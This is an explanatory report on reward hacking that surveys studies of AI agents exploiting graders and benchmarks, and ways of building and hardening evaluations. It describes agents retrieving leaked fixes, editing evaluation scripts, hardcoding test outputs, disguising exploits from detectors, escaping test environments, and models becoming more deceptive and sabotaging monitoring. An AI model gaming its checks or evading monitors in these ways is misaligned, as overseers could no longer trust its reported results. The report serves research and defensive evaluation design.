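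Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the true scores and the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising is merely useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on the distribution of the errors. Harm is more likely when that distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are relatively common.

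### A judge that became easier to please

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model accepted more and more of its own answers while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made the kinds of answer it had accepted more likely. Zhou checked the answers against a separate answer key that was not used in training.

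Even before training, the judge approved 65% of wrong answers, and about 72% of the answers it approved were wrong. After training, it approved 91% of wrong answers. Because the same model produced and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou tested this by using the original judge, unchanged, and it also approved far more of the new wrong answers. The errors had become more convincing, even though the wrong answers the judge approved were shorter on average than before.

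A control run used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, so the training method alone was not responsible. Zhou also shows how large the gap can get. If m is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − s) × f − s × m,

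which can never exceed 1 − s. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and this one reached 74. When the models could write out their reasoning, accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points.

### How often agents exploit tests

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up code. The shortcuts occur in ordinary test setups, such as using an index of the answers stored near the input files. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's environment checked the results on hidden data, while a separate program searched the agent's activity log for exploits. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand, and found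 three false alarms and no missed exploits.

The exploit rate ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows seven of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
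| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, which is a strong pattern overall, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually. When tasks formed a chain, exploitation rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

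DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned mainly by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times higher. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploitation, but not as a clean test of its effect, because other parts of the later training differed.

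Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model exploited the grader in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. When the model was asked to use only methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests few runs per wording, so the rise to 95% could easily be due to chance.

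### Looked-up answers on public coding tests

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs whose fixes are already public, so a model can often find the answer by searching the web. In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor published Jain's audit, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The audit used a second model to review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Without seeing which attempts had passed, the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

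Cursor then removed the project histories and blocked most internet access. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), which describes an academic correction of the same benchmark, reports that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points.

The 63% is much larger than the 14-point fall in Opus's score. If Opus looked up 63% of its successes, it solved about 55% of all tasks by retrieval and 32% on its own. It still solved 73% when it could not look up the answers, so it could apparently have worked out about three quarters of the fixes it looked up. The audit therefore measures how readily the model takes shortcuts, so the 14-point fall is a better estimate of how much those shortcuts inflated its score.

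Even that estimate may be too high, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as online documentation. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it sells a model and promotes its own benchmark of private code, but it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points at the highest effort setting when the leaks were open, but by 6.0 points when they were closed. About 60% of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the leaks.

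### Training with and without blocking

A shortcut that distorts a test can also change the model if it earns rewards during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares training runs with and without a filter on attempts to fetch the original project. The Qwen team had already removed the obvious leaks, including later versions of the code and links to the public repository. Without the filter, the agent still found new ways to retrieve the fixes as it became more capable. With the filter, the team found in manual checks that this behaviour had effectively disappeared, and the agent learned to work for longer, with its average rising from 50 to 130 turns per task.

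Other developers have seen similar behaviour. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B searched for leaked fixes during training in environments that still contained them. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly, and the improvement turned out to come from an exploit.

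*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed figures. The Qwen team trained one model normally and another with a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalised suspicious retrieval of solutions. The table shows results averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
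| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A designer who looked only at the tests would choose the unmonitored model, which leads the monitored model by 7.7 points overall but trails it by 20.3 points on clean passes, meaning those without a flagged shortcut. Towards the end of the unmonitored model's training, its clean pass rate dropped sharply while its overall pass rate stayed high. Some of that drop may not reflect a loss of ability, because the clean rate counts a looked-up fix as a failure even if the model could have written it. The monitor also defines what counts as clean, so any shortcut it misses makes the monitored model look better than it is.

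Some shortcuts succeed more often than others. In the team's training data, 60.0% of all attempts passed, compared with 72.3% of those that retrieved a solution and 41.5% of those that interfered with the evaluation code. Rewards therefore favoured retrieval most clearly. But the low figure for interference doesn't prove that it was useless, because agents may have tried it mostly on tasks they were already failing.

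The same study found that when a judging model scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the learner raised its scores by writing longer and longer code. Code length stayed stable when the judge operated the pages and assessed how they behaved.

### Do stronger models exploit more?

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit their graders more. Cursor's results suggest that newer models exploit more, except for the GPT models. Tests with deliberately impossible coding tasks, which models can pass only by taking a shortcut, also found that stronger models exploit more, except for Claude. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set of software tasks. But on SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding projects, more capable models exploited less.

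In Thaman's results, ability explains little of the difference in how often models exploit tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never exploited the standard tasks and the other did so in 11.8% of runs. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised a reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, so this result is weak evidence about current agents.

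Some of the disagreement may come from differences in task difficulty. A stronger model has fewer failures to disguise, but it may also be better at finding faults in the grader. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks and gets 5% of its failures past the grader. Then 4.0% of all its attempts are false passes. A stronger model that solves 60% and gets 8% of its failures past the grader has a false-pass rate of only 3.2%. If its developers then move it to harder tasks, where it solves 20% and still gets 8% of its failures past the grader, the rate rises to 6.4%. This calculation leaves out shortcuts on tasks that the model could have solved without them, which seem to have been common in Cursor's audit.

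The environment matters just as much. Closing the leaks in Cursor's tests lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. METR reported that the same model tried to exploit the grader in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another coding benchmark. Attempts and score gains are different measures, but the contrast is large enough to show that a model's exploit rate depends on the test.

There is better evidence that exploits have become more sophisticated. According to Rogero, they now involve more steps, and models that are blocked from using one exploit often look for another. In a few incidents in 2026, models left their test environments and attacked outside computer systems, apparently to find answers. A stronger model may therefore be harder to contain even if it exploits graders less often.

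### Effects on other behaviour

Learning to exploit a grader can change what a model does on unrelated tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to exploit graders during training on coding tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in casual conversation could therefore conclude that the problem was gone.

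Thaman cites other research in which training on low-stakes exploits led models to find new ones and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. These experiments don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training, where exploits may make up a small share of rewarded attempts.

The instructions a model gets during training seem to affect how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the exploit itself. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model may still learn the exploit, but Anthropic found that other bad behaviour spread less. This may be because the model is learning to do something permitted rather than to break rules. Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it.

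Training may also teach a model a more general tendency to satisfy its grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested the model o3 in cases where it believed its grader and its human instructions favoured different answers. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed.

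## Building a grader that resists exploitation

Learners drift towards whatever their grader rewards, so a designer should assume that the learner will eventually find any fault in the grader. Patching individual faults achieves little while the learner can still edit the grader, so the designer first lists what the learner can read and write, then moves the grading out of its reach. The designer then hides some of the tests and calibrates the grader on answers of known quality. Somebody should try to exploit the grader before it goes into use, and somebody who has never seen it should recheck the result after the run.

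### Listing what the learner can reach

The list covers every file, program and service that can affect the score, and notes whether the learner can read or change each one. The mail-order shop's agent has to read customers' messages and rewrite its page of instructions. It doesn't need the staff's answers or the grading program, but it can read the answers and edit the program if everything sits in one directory. Network access is also on the list, since the answers may be online.

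*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past cases of reward hacking into eight classes of flaw and provides a checklist for avoiding them. The table pairs each class with a typical fix.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | Grade in a separate environment |
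| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep answers out of the agent's files and restrict its internet access |
| Agent's input runs as code | The evaluator executes text that the agent wrote | Treat the text as data and check its format |
| Judge open to instructions | The agent's answer can tell a judging model what verdict to give | Mark off the answer clearly and cross-check the verdict with fixed rules |
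| Weak text matching | A reply passes because it contains the right words somewhere | Require an exact or near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader skips a check, or does not count a crash as a failure | Run an agent that does nothing and investigate any points it earns |
| Trust in reports the agent can alter | The evaluator accepts a test log or result file without checking it | Work out the result outside the agent's reach |
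| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights | Grant only what each task requires |

The shop's folder-name check is a case of weak text matching.

To find such flaws automatically, the researchers built BenchJack, a coding agent that maps how a benchmark scores tasks, searches the code for the eight classes of flaw, and writes an exploit to prove that the flaws matter. In May 2026 they reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the ten, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and the few that affected every task caused most of the damage. On six benchmarks, the main flaw was a shared environment, reliance on reports that the agent being tested could alter, or both.

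These scores measure what an attacker can do after reading all the evaluation code, which most agents under test can't see in full. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks but showed them only the task descriptions. The models found exploits for 16% of them. Hiding the grading code therefore offers some protection, but not much for a public benchmark, whose code may be in a model's training data.

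### Moving the grading out of reach

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how well two barriers protect a grader from exploitation. Their agents edited code to improve three machine-learning models, in a workspace that also held the evaluation script and the test data. One barrier computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept elsewhere, so the agent's changes to its own copy had no effect. The other blocked access to the test data during training. Against a scripted attacker that tried both to alter the script and to read the test data, each barrier alone stopped one kind of attack and gave no protection against the other, while the two together stopped every attack.

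Agents told only to improve the score tampered with the evaluation in half of their runs and never read the test data. Locking the evaluation reduced successful tampering to zero but raised the median running time by 25% to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, locking and blocking together added only about 2% to the running time.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. The two models were small, and each ran in two agent designs that contributed equal numbers of runs. One design may have always changed the evaluation script while the other never did, which would give a rate of exactly 50%. The file log could also miss reads made through a separate process.

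When an evaluator has to run the agent's program, that program can interfere with the tests around it, even if the grader is a clean copy. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework that separates running the tests from judging the results. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment. A trusted program outside that environment sends in test inputs, receives the outputs and compares them with the expected answers. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns every second letter, the trusted program sends in "abcdef" and checks that "ace" comes back. The expected answer never enters the environment, so even code that has taken over the environment still has to produce the right answer.

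Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench's verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. When attackers could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the others passed by exploiting weak tests in the original tasks. Separation stops a learner from forging a verdict, but it doesn't fix weak tests.

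A system that edits its own scaffold must also be prevented from editing its grader. *Harmony Harness* (2026) warns that rules inside a scaffold cannot protect scoring files that the scaffold can write to, so the protection has to come from outside. *MELD* (2026), a system of research agents, keeps its scoring programs outside the agents' workspace and restores the protected files before each evaluation.

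### Hiding part of the tests

A learner that can't modify the grader can still tailor itself to the tests. The usual defence is to give it a public score on some tests and keep a private score on others. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) uses a simple version of this, with 600 training examples, 200 public test examples whose labels the agent can read, and 200 private ones. If an agent uses the public labels as a shortcut, its public score is inflated relative to its private score, and evaluators can detect the shortcut from the gap.

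In *Harmony Harness*, a search for better scaffolds on a secure-coding benchmark reached a perfect score on its 30 search tasks, up from 46.7% with the original scaffold, but the result was an artefact. A search can get such a score by writing the search tasks into the scaffold. The paper therefore relies on tasks that were not used in the search, where its system scored 86.7% on familiar kinds of task and 66.7% on unfamiliar kinds.

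When one agent improves another, an evaluation with "private" grades needs to specify which agent cannot see them. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the research agents never see the private grades used to select among them. The system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites of their code, and the best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. But the agent proposing the rewrites could see earlier private grades, so the private tasks were a selection set for that agent, and the researchers needed four outside benchmarks to confirm the gains. On a separate family of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the system did not select for lower rates. Private grading may have favoured agents whose improvements were real, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single run.

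Hiding information also makes learning harder. *MoMHa* (2026), a system that optimises scaffolds, reached a best accuracy of 57.0% when its optimiser received a full record of each attempt and 41.0% when it received only scores. Adding written summaries to the scores lowered accuracy to 34.9%, perhaps because the summaries hid which step had failed. *EMHO* (2026), which improves the scaffolds of simulated robots, achieved 76.7 with full records and a history of earlier changes, and 63.3 with only the score as feedback.

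Both comparisons use tasks from the search, so some of the advantage of detailed feedback may come from overfitting. A designer can keep most of the benefit by giving full records for the public tests and, for the private tests, revealing only whether the gate accepted a change.

### Calibrating on known answers

Before trusting a grader, the designer should run it on answers whose quality is known. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two properties that the designer can check this way. A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a passing result means that the agent succeeded.

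The benchmark τ-bench, in which agents serve customers, violates task validity. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the booking database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks with no knowledge of ticket rules. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. The grader could distinguish a correct refusal from an empty reply by also requiring the agent to explain why it refused.

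SWE-bench Verified violates outcome validity because its tests are incomplete, so an incorrect software patch can pass them. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Graders can also be too strict. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks stopped working when websites changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

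The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. For one kind of attack, its grader looked for a certain command in the database log but didn't check whether the command had run. This flaw inflated success rates by 32.5 points.

The shop could test its grader on an empty reply, a reply naming all six folders, the right folder name alone, and the right name in a sentence. A grader that accepts only a bare folder name would reject the reply naming all six, but it would also reject the right name in a sentence, so the shop would have to tell the agent which format to use.

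*Harness or Model?* (2026), which compares coding agents on private tasks, requires each task's known solution to pass, the unmodified code to fail, and repeated grading to give the same result. Its first full grading pass still produced 85 errors because a disk filled up. A grader should therefore report "could not grade" separately from "wrong". When AI agents write the grader, they should not see the calibration answers. *Veritas* (2026) enforces this by completely separating the code that generates graders from the code that compares them with official labels.

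Calibrating a grader requires many bad answers to rule out rare false passes. If the grader rejects all n of them, its false-pass rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 80 rejections the rate could still be nearly 4%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Even then, the bound applies only to wrong answers like those in the set, and a learner under selection pressure will produce different ones.

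### Attacking the grader before use

Attacking a grader before release can find some of those answers. After BenchJack audited the benchmarks, it worked with a second coding agent that patched them. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks in these four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) fell from nearly all to under 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld.

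According to Wang and colleagues, patches could not secure the other benchmarks because of their basic design. An agent that runs in the same environment as the grader can also interfere with whatever a patch adds, so these benchmarks need a new design. SWE-bench Pro complicates this explanation, since the researchers list isolation failure as one of its main flaws but still managed to repair it. SplitBench supports the explanation, because patches could not secure Terminal-Bench, but most of its tasks could move to a design that separates the agent from the grader.

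An agent that only blocks exploits may make the grader reject valid solutions, since a grader that rejects everything is impossible to exploit. Zhong and colleagues therefore use three agents. One attacks the grader, one repairs it, and one attempts the task honestly to check that valid solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics processors, they saved time by replacing the honest agent with a single reference solution. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution in the test, because its defences blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution didn't use. Loosening two defences raised acceptance of honest solutions to between 92% and 98% while still blocking the attacks.

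With an honest agent in the loop on Terminal-Bench, attacks by a stronger model fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. For example, in a task about repairing a statistical model, a new check rejected solutions that legitimately changed the model's objective.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protected valid solutions better. The method first moves grading to a separate environment, then alternates attacks and repairs. It accepts a repair only after a review, a rerun of known valid solutions and a fresh honest attempt. A weaker model made the attacks and repairs, and stronger models tested the result. The table gives the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

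| Type of attempt | Original grader | After separation | After 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attack without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits but barely hindered an attacker that could read the grader's code. Repairs without separation did little better, and that attacker still succeeded 92.8% of the time. Without the checks on repairs, its success rate fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts still passed.

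Since the attackers had instructions to cheat, these figures measure how well the grader resists attack, not how often agents cheat. But the remaining 63.1% shows that such a grader is unreliable once its code leaks. Houlamy and colleagues point out that its verdict still comes from the environment that runs the agent's code.

Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the grader alone. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as after an ordinary deletion, so the designer has to rebuild the environment or drop the task.

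### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a one-person project that combines all of these steps. Its agents work on research problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding smaller quantum circuits. They improved on four published results in quantum information over six days in October 2026, with model costs of about $180.

The system is divided into a genome, which the agents may edit, and a kernel, which they may not. The genome contains prompts, tools, skills and a playbook of lessons. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the private data, the gate, the spending limits and the record of earlier versions. The genome should include anything an agent might legitimately want to change, but nothing that would let it change its own grade, which belongs in the kernel. The kernel also keeps its own record of what each agent runs and scores every solution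 in a fresh environment.

The agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, such as later observations of the same stars, a private score on that data determines which results count. If a task has only an exact check, the private score comes from running the same check again.

An agent may also propose changes to the genome, up to 12 files at a time. The kernel scores the old and new versions from 0 to 1 on familiar tasks and on held-out tasks. It rejects the change if either score falls by more than 0.03 or running costs rise to more than 1.5 times the old level. It treats a gain above 0.3 as an anomaly and holds the change until a person reviews it.

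The gate has fully tested only one proposal, which added four lessons to the playbook. The lessons raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected them. The held-out score couldn't have improved because it was already at its maximum of 1. All the discoveries therefore came from the original genome, and the project provides better evidence about graders than about self-improvement.

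Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round.

| Task | Fault in the scoring | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model that can add two ten-digit numbers | Weights written as constants in the code didn't count, so an agent reported a model with one parameter | Count those constants, which gives five parameters |
| Larger quantum code on seven qubits | Partial credit let an unconfirmed near miss outscore a confirmed solution | Give partial credit only very close to a solution |
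| Planet search, first version | The scorer accepted dips in starlight of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet can't block more than 100% | Add physical limits and tests for instrument faults |
| Planet search, second version | Signals seen only once or twice earned unlimited credit, so an agent submitted 279 of them | Require at least three events and limit credit for the others |

Ganesan credits private data and calibration, rather than better prompts, with making the results trustworthy. But the private score can't have helped with the quantum code, because it only repeated the same check. The final scorer for the planet search accepts 47 of 60 known candidates from one source, 30 of 49 known planets from another, and none of 80 random fakes. It misses many real planets, and its true acceptance rate for random fakes could still be nearly 4%.

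### A score that pointed the wrong way

In the system's autonomous mode, agents also choose the problem and write the grader. One agent prepares the task, including at least four calibration cases with known results, and the kernel runs those cases. Another agent attacks the grader, and the kernel replays every exploit that agent writes. After the search, a fresh agent receives only the problem statement and the best solution, and writes its own checker. The kernel then compares the two results.

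Ganesan ran this sequence three times, and each run ended in a tie with the published record. In the first run, the auditing agent found that the task gave the record for a type of error-correcting code as 215 codewords, but a public leaderboard already listed one with 223. Without that audit, the system could have rediscovered a known code and reported it as a new record.

The second run looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent preparing the task wanted 175 comparisons to score 1 and 186 to score 0, but entered the two ends of the range in the wrong order. For a network with c comparisons, the kernel therefore calculated

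score = (c − 175) / 11 instead of (186 − c) / 11.

A poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364.

The calibration step tested whether the grader measured each case correctly, but not whether better cases scored higher. The auditing agent read the range as its author had intended, so it shared the author's error. It reported a score of 0.545 for the record. The independent checker never saw the score and could only confirm that the chosen network worked. The agent writing the report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 didn't match, but didn't work out why.

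No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the mistake didn't affect the outcome. If one had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards. The recheck and the report use only the highest-scoring solution, so the new record would have gone unreported. This kind of recheck can catch false successes, but it misses real ones that the grader scored too low. Ganesan proposes checking during calibration that better answers score higher. Rechecking a few low-scoring solutions could also expose the fault.

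### The cost of preparing the grader

The table gives a rare breakdown of model costs, in dollars, for the evaluator and the search it guides in the three autonomous runs.

| Phase | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and writing the grader | 3.99 | 2.03 | 4.66 |
| Auditing the grader | 1.90 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Searching for a solution | 3.46 | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| Independent check and report | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

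Preparing and auditing the task took 53% of the total, and the search took 41%. Preparation includes reading the literature to choose a problem, so not all of that 53% is evaluation work. The searches were also short, at six attempts each. A longer search would increase the search's share without adding to the work of writing the grader.

Model costs also leave out human work. In a separate project to design a more energy-efficient chip, Ganesan had to correct the evaluator four times. The score range was reversed, the maximum score was too easy to reach, some simulations produced no output, and the program that counted design errors read the wrong figure. Each fault would have put wrong numbers in the results if nobody had read the logs, though none favoured a particular design.

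## Detecting exploitation and maintaining an evaluation

Reading the logs exposed the four faults in Ganesan's chip project, but nobody can read every log of an evaluation in daily use. Attacks before release, like BenchJack's, find only the exploits that the attacker thinks of. A designer therefore needs automatic ways to flag suspicious attempts while the learner is running, and a plan for what to do when the evaluation turns out to be wrong.

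### Hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can run visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. A reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. *SpecBench* measures the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

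The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model. The gap between their visible and hidden pass rates never exceeded 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. In the most blatant case, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

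Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but by that standard the genuine compiler, with a gap of 10 points, would also count as a hack. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but someone has to read the code to find out why. Hidden tests also miss any shortcut that works on both sets, such as copying a leaked solution.

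Showing the agents some combined tests reduced the database gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the C compiler gap by 25 points.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed the doubt about honest mistakes by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, which made honest success impossible. For example, if the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to reject 7. The agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a pass almost always means the agent violated its instructions. For the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers also checked that both the original fix and the unchanged program failed the altered tests.

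GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short contest problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under a looser instruction to 1% when the instruction told it to stop and point out any flawed test. On SWE-bench, letting it hand a faulty task to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Giving a model an acceptable alternative may work better than prohibiting cheating, since "Please do not cheat" made no difference in METR's 2025 test, but METR used different models and tasks.

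These rates measure how an agent behaves when it can't succeed honestly, not how often it takes shortcuts on tasks it could solve. Some of the violations are also fairly benign, because a user might welcome an agent that corrects an obviously wrong test.

Impossible tasks are perhaps most useful for checking other detectors, because the designer knows which attempts involved cheating. Judging models caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on contest problems. On SWE-bench, where the code spans many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the agent explained its violation as a way to stay compatible with older software, and the judge accepted that explanation.

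### Three detectors on the same runs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared ways to detect exploitation on 154 hard contest problems that agents could mostly solve honestly. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI worked in folders where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem, checked the test files for changes, and had judging models read each problem and the final program. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

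| Detector | What it found | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, of which 7 were exploits | 4 of the 14 were honest mistakes and 3 were rough partial solutions; other partial solutions passed every test |
| File check | One edited test script and several deleted ones, all by Gemini | Gemini's programs were correct anyway, and the check can't detect answers written into a program |
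| Judging model (GPT-5) | 10 of 12 known exploits by Codex and Claude Code | 3 false alarms; both missed exploits involved a faulty test that the judge had not seen |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judging models are highly effective on clear cases. The evidence is thin, because two misses out of 12 exploits are compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 48%. The 12 also leave out any exploit that every detector missed, unless a spot check found it. For work on large projects, the lower detection rates from ImpossibleBench are a better guide.

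Faulty tasks also lead to exploits. The tests for nine of the problems rejected some correct answers or contained an error. Codex wrote the expected answers into its program on four of those nine problems and on one of the other 145.

Even a good detector gives a misleading count when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are exploits, and the detector catches 60% of exploits but also flags 5% of honest attempts. It flags 12 exploits and 49 honest attempts, so the flagged rate is 6.1% although the true rate is 2%. If a is the share of exploits it catches and b the share of honest attempts it flags, then

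true rate = (flagged rate − b) / (a − b).

A designer can estimate a with impossible tasks and b by reading a sample of honest attempts.

### Training against a detector

Adding the detector to the reward, so that the learner is penalised when caught, can train it to disguise its exploits. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 30% of the time, while exploits always pass unless the detector catches them. It catches 90% of open exploits and 20% of disguised ones. If a pass earns 1 point and a caught exploit earns nothing, the average rewards are 0.3 for honest work, 0.1 for open exploits and 0.8 for disguised ones. A penalty of 3 points for each caught exploit would reduce the average reward for disguised exploits to 0.2, below honest work, but only while the detector still catches one in five of them. The same penalty would apply to honest attempts that the detector flags by mistake.

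Under this kind of pressure, wrong answers from Zhou's self-judging model began to fool even the unchanged original judge. Some of the drop in shortcuts flagged by the Qwen team's monitor could likewise be because the model disguised them.

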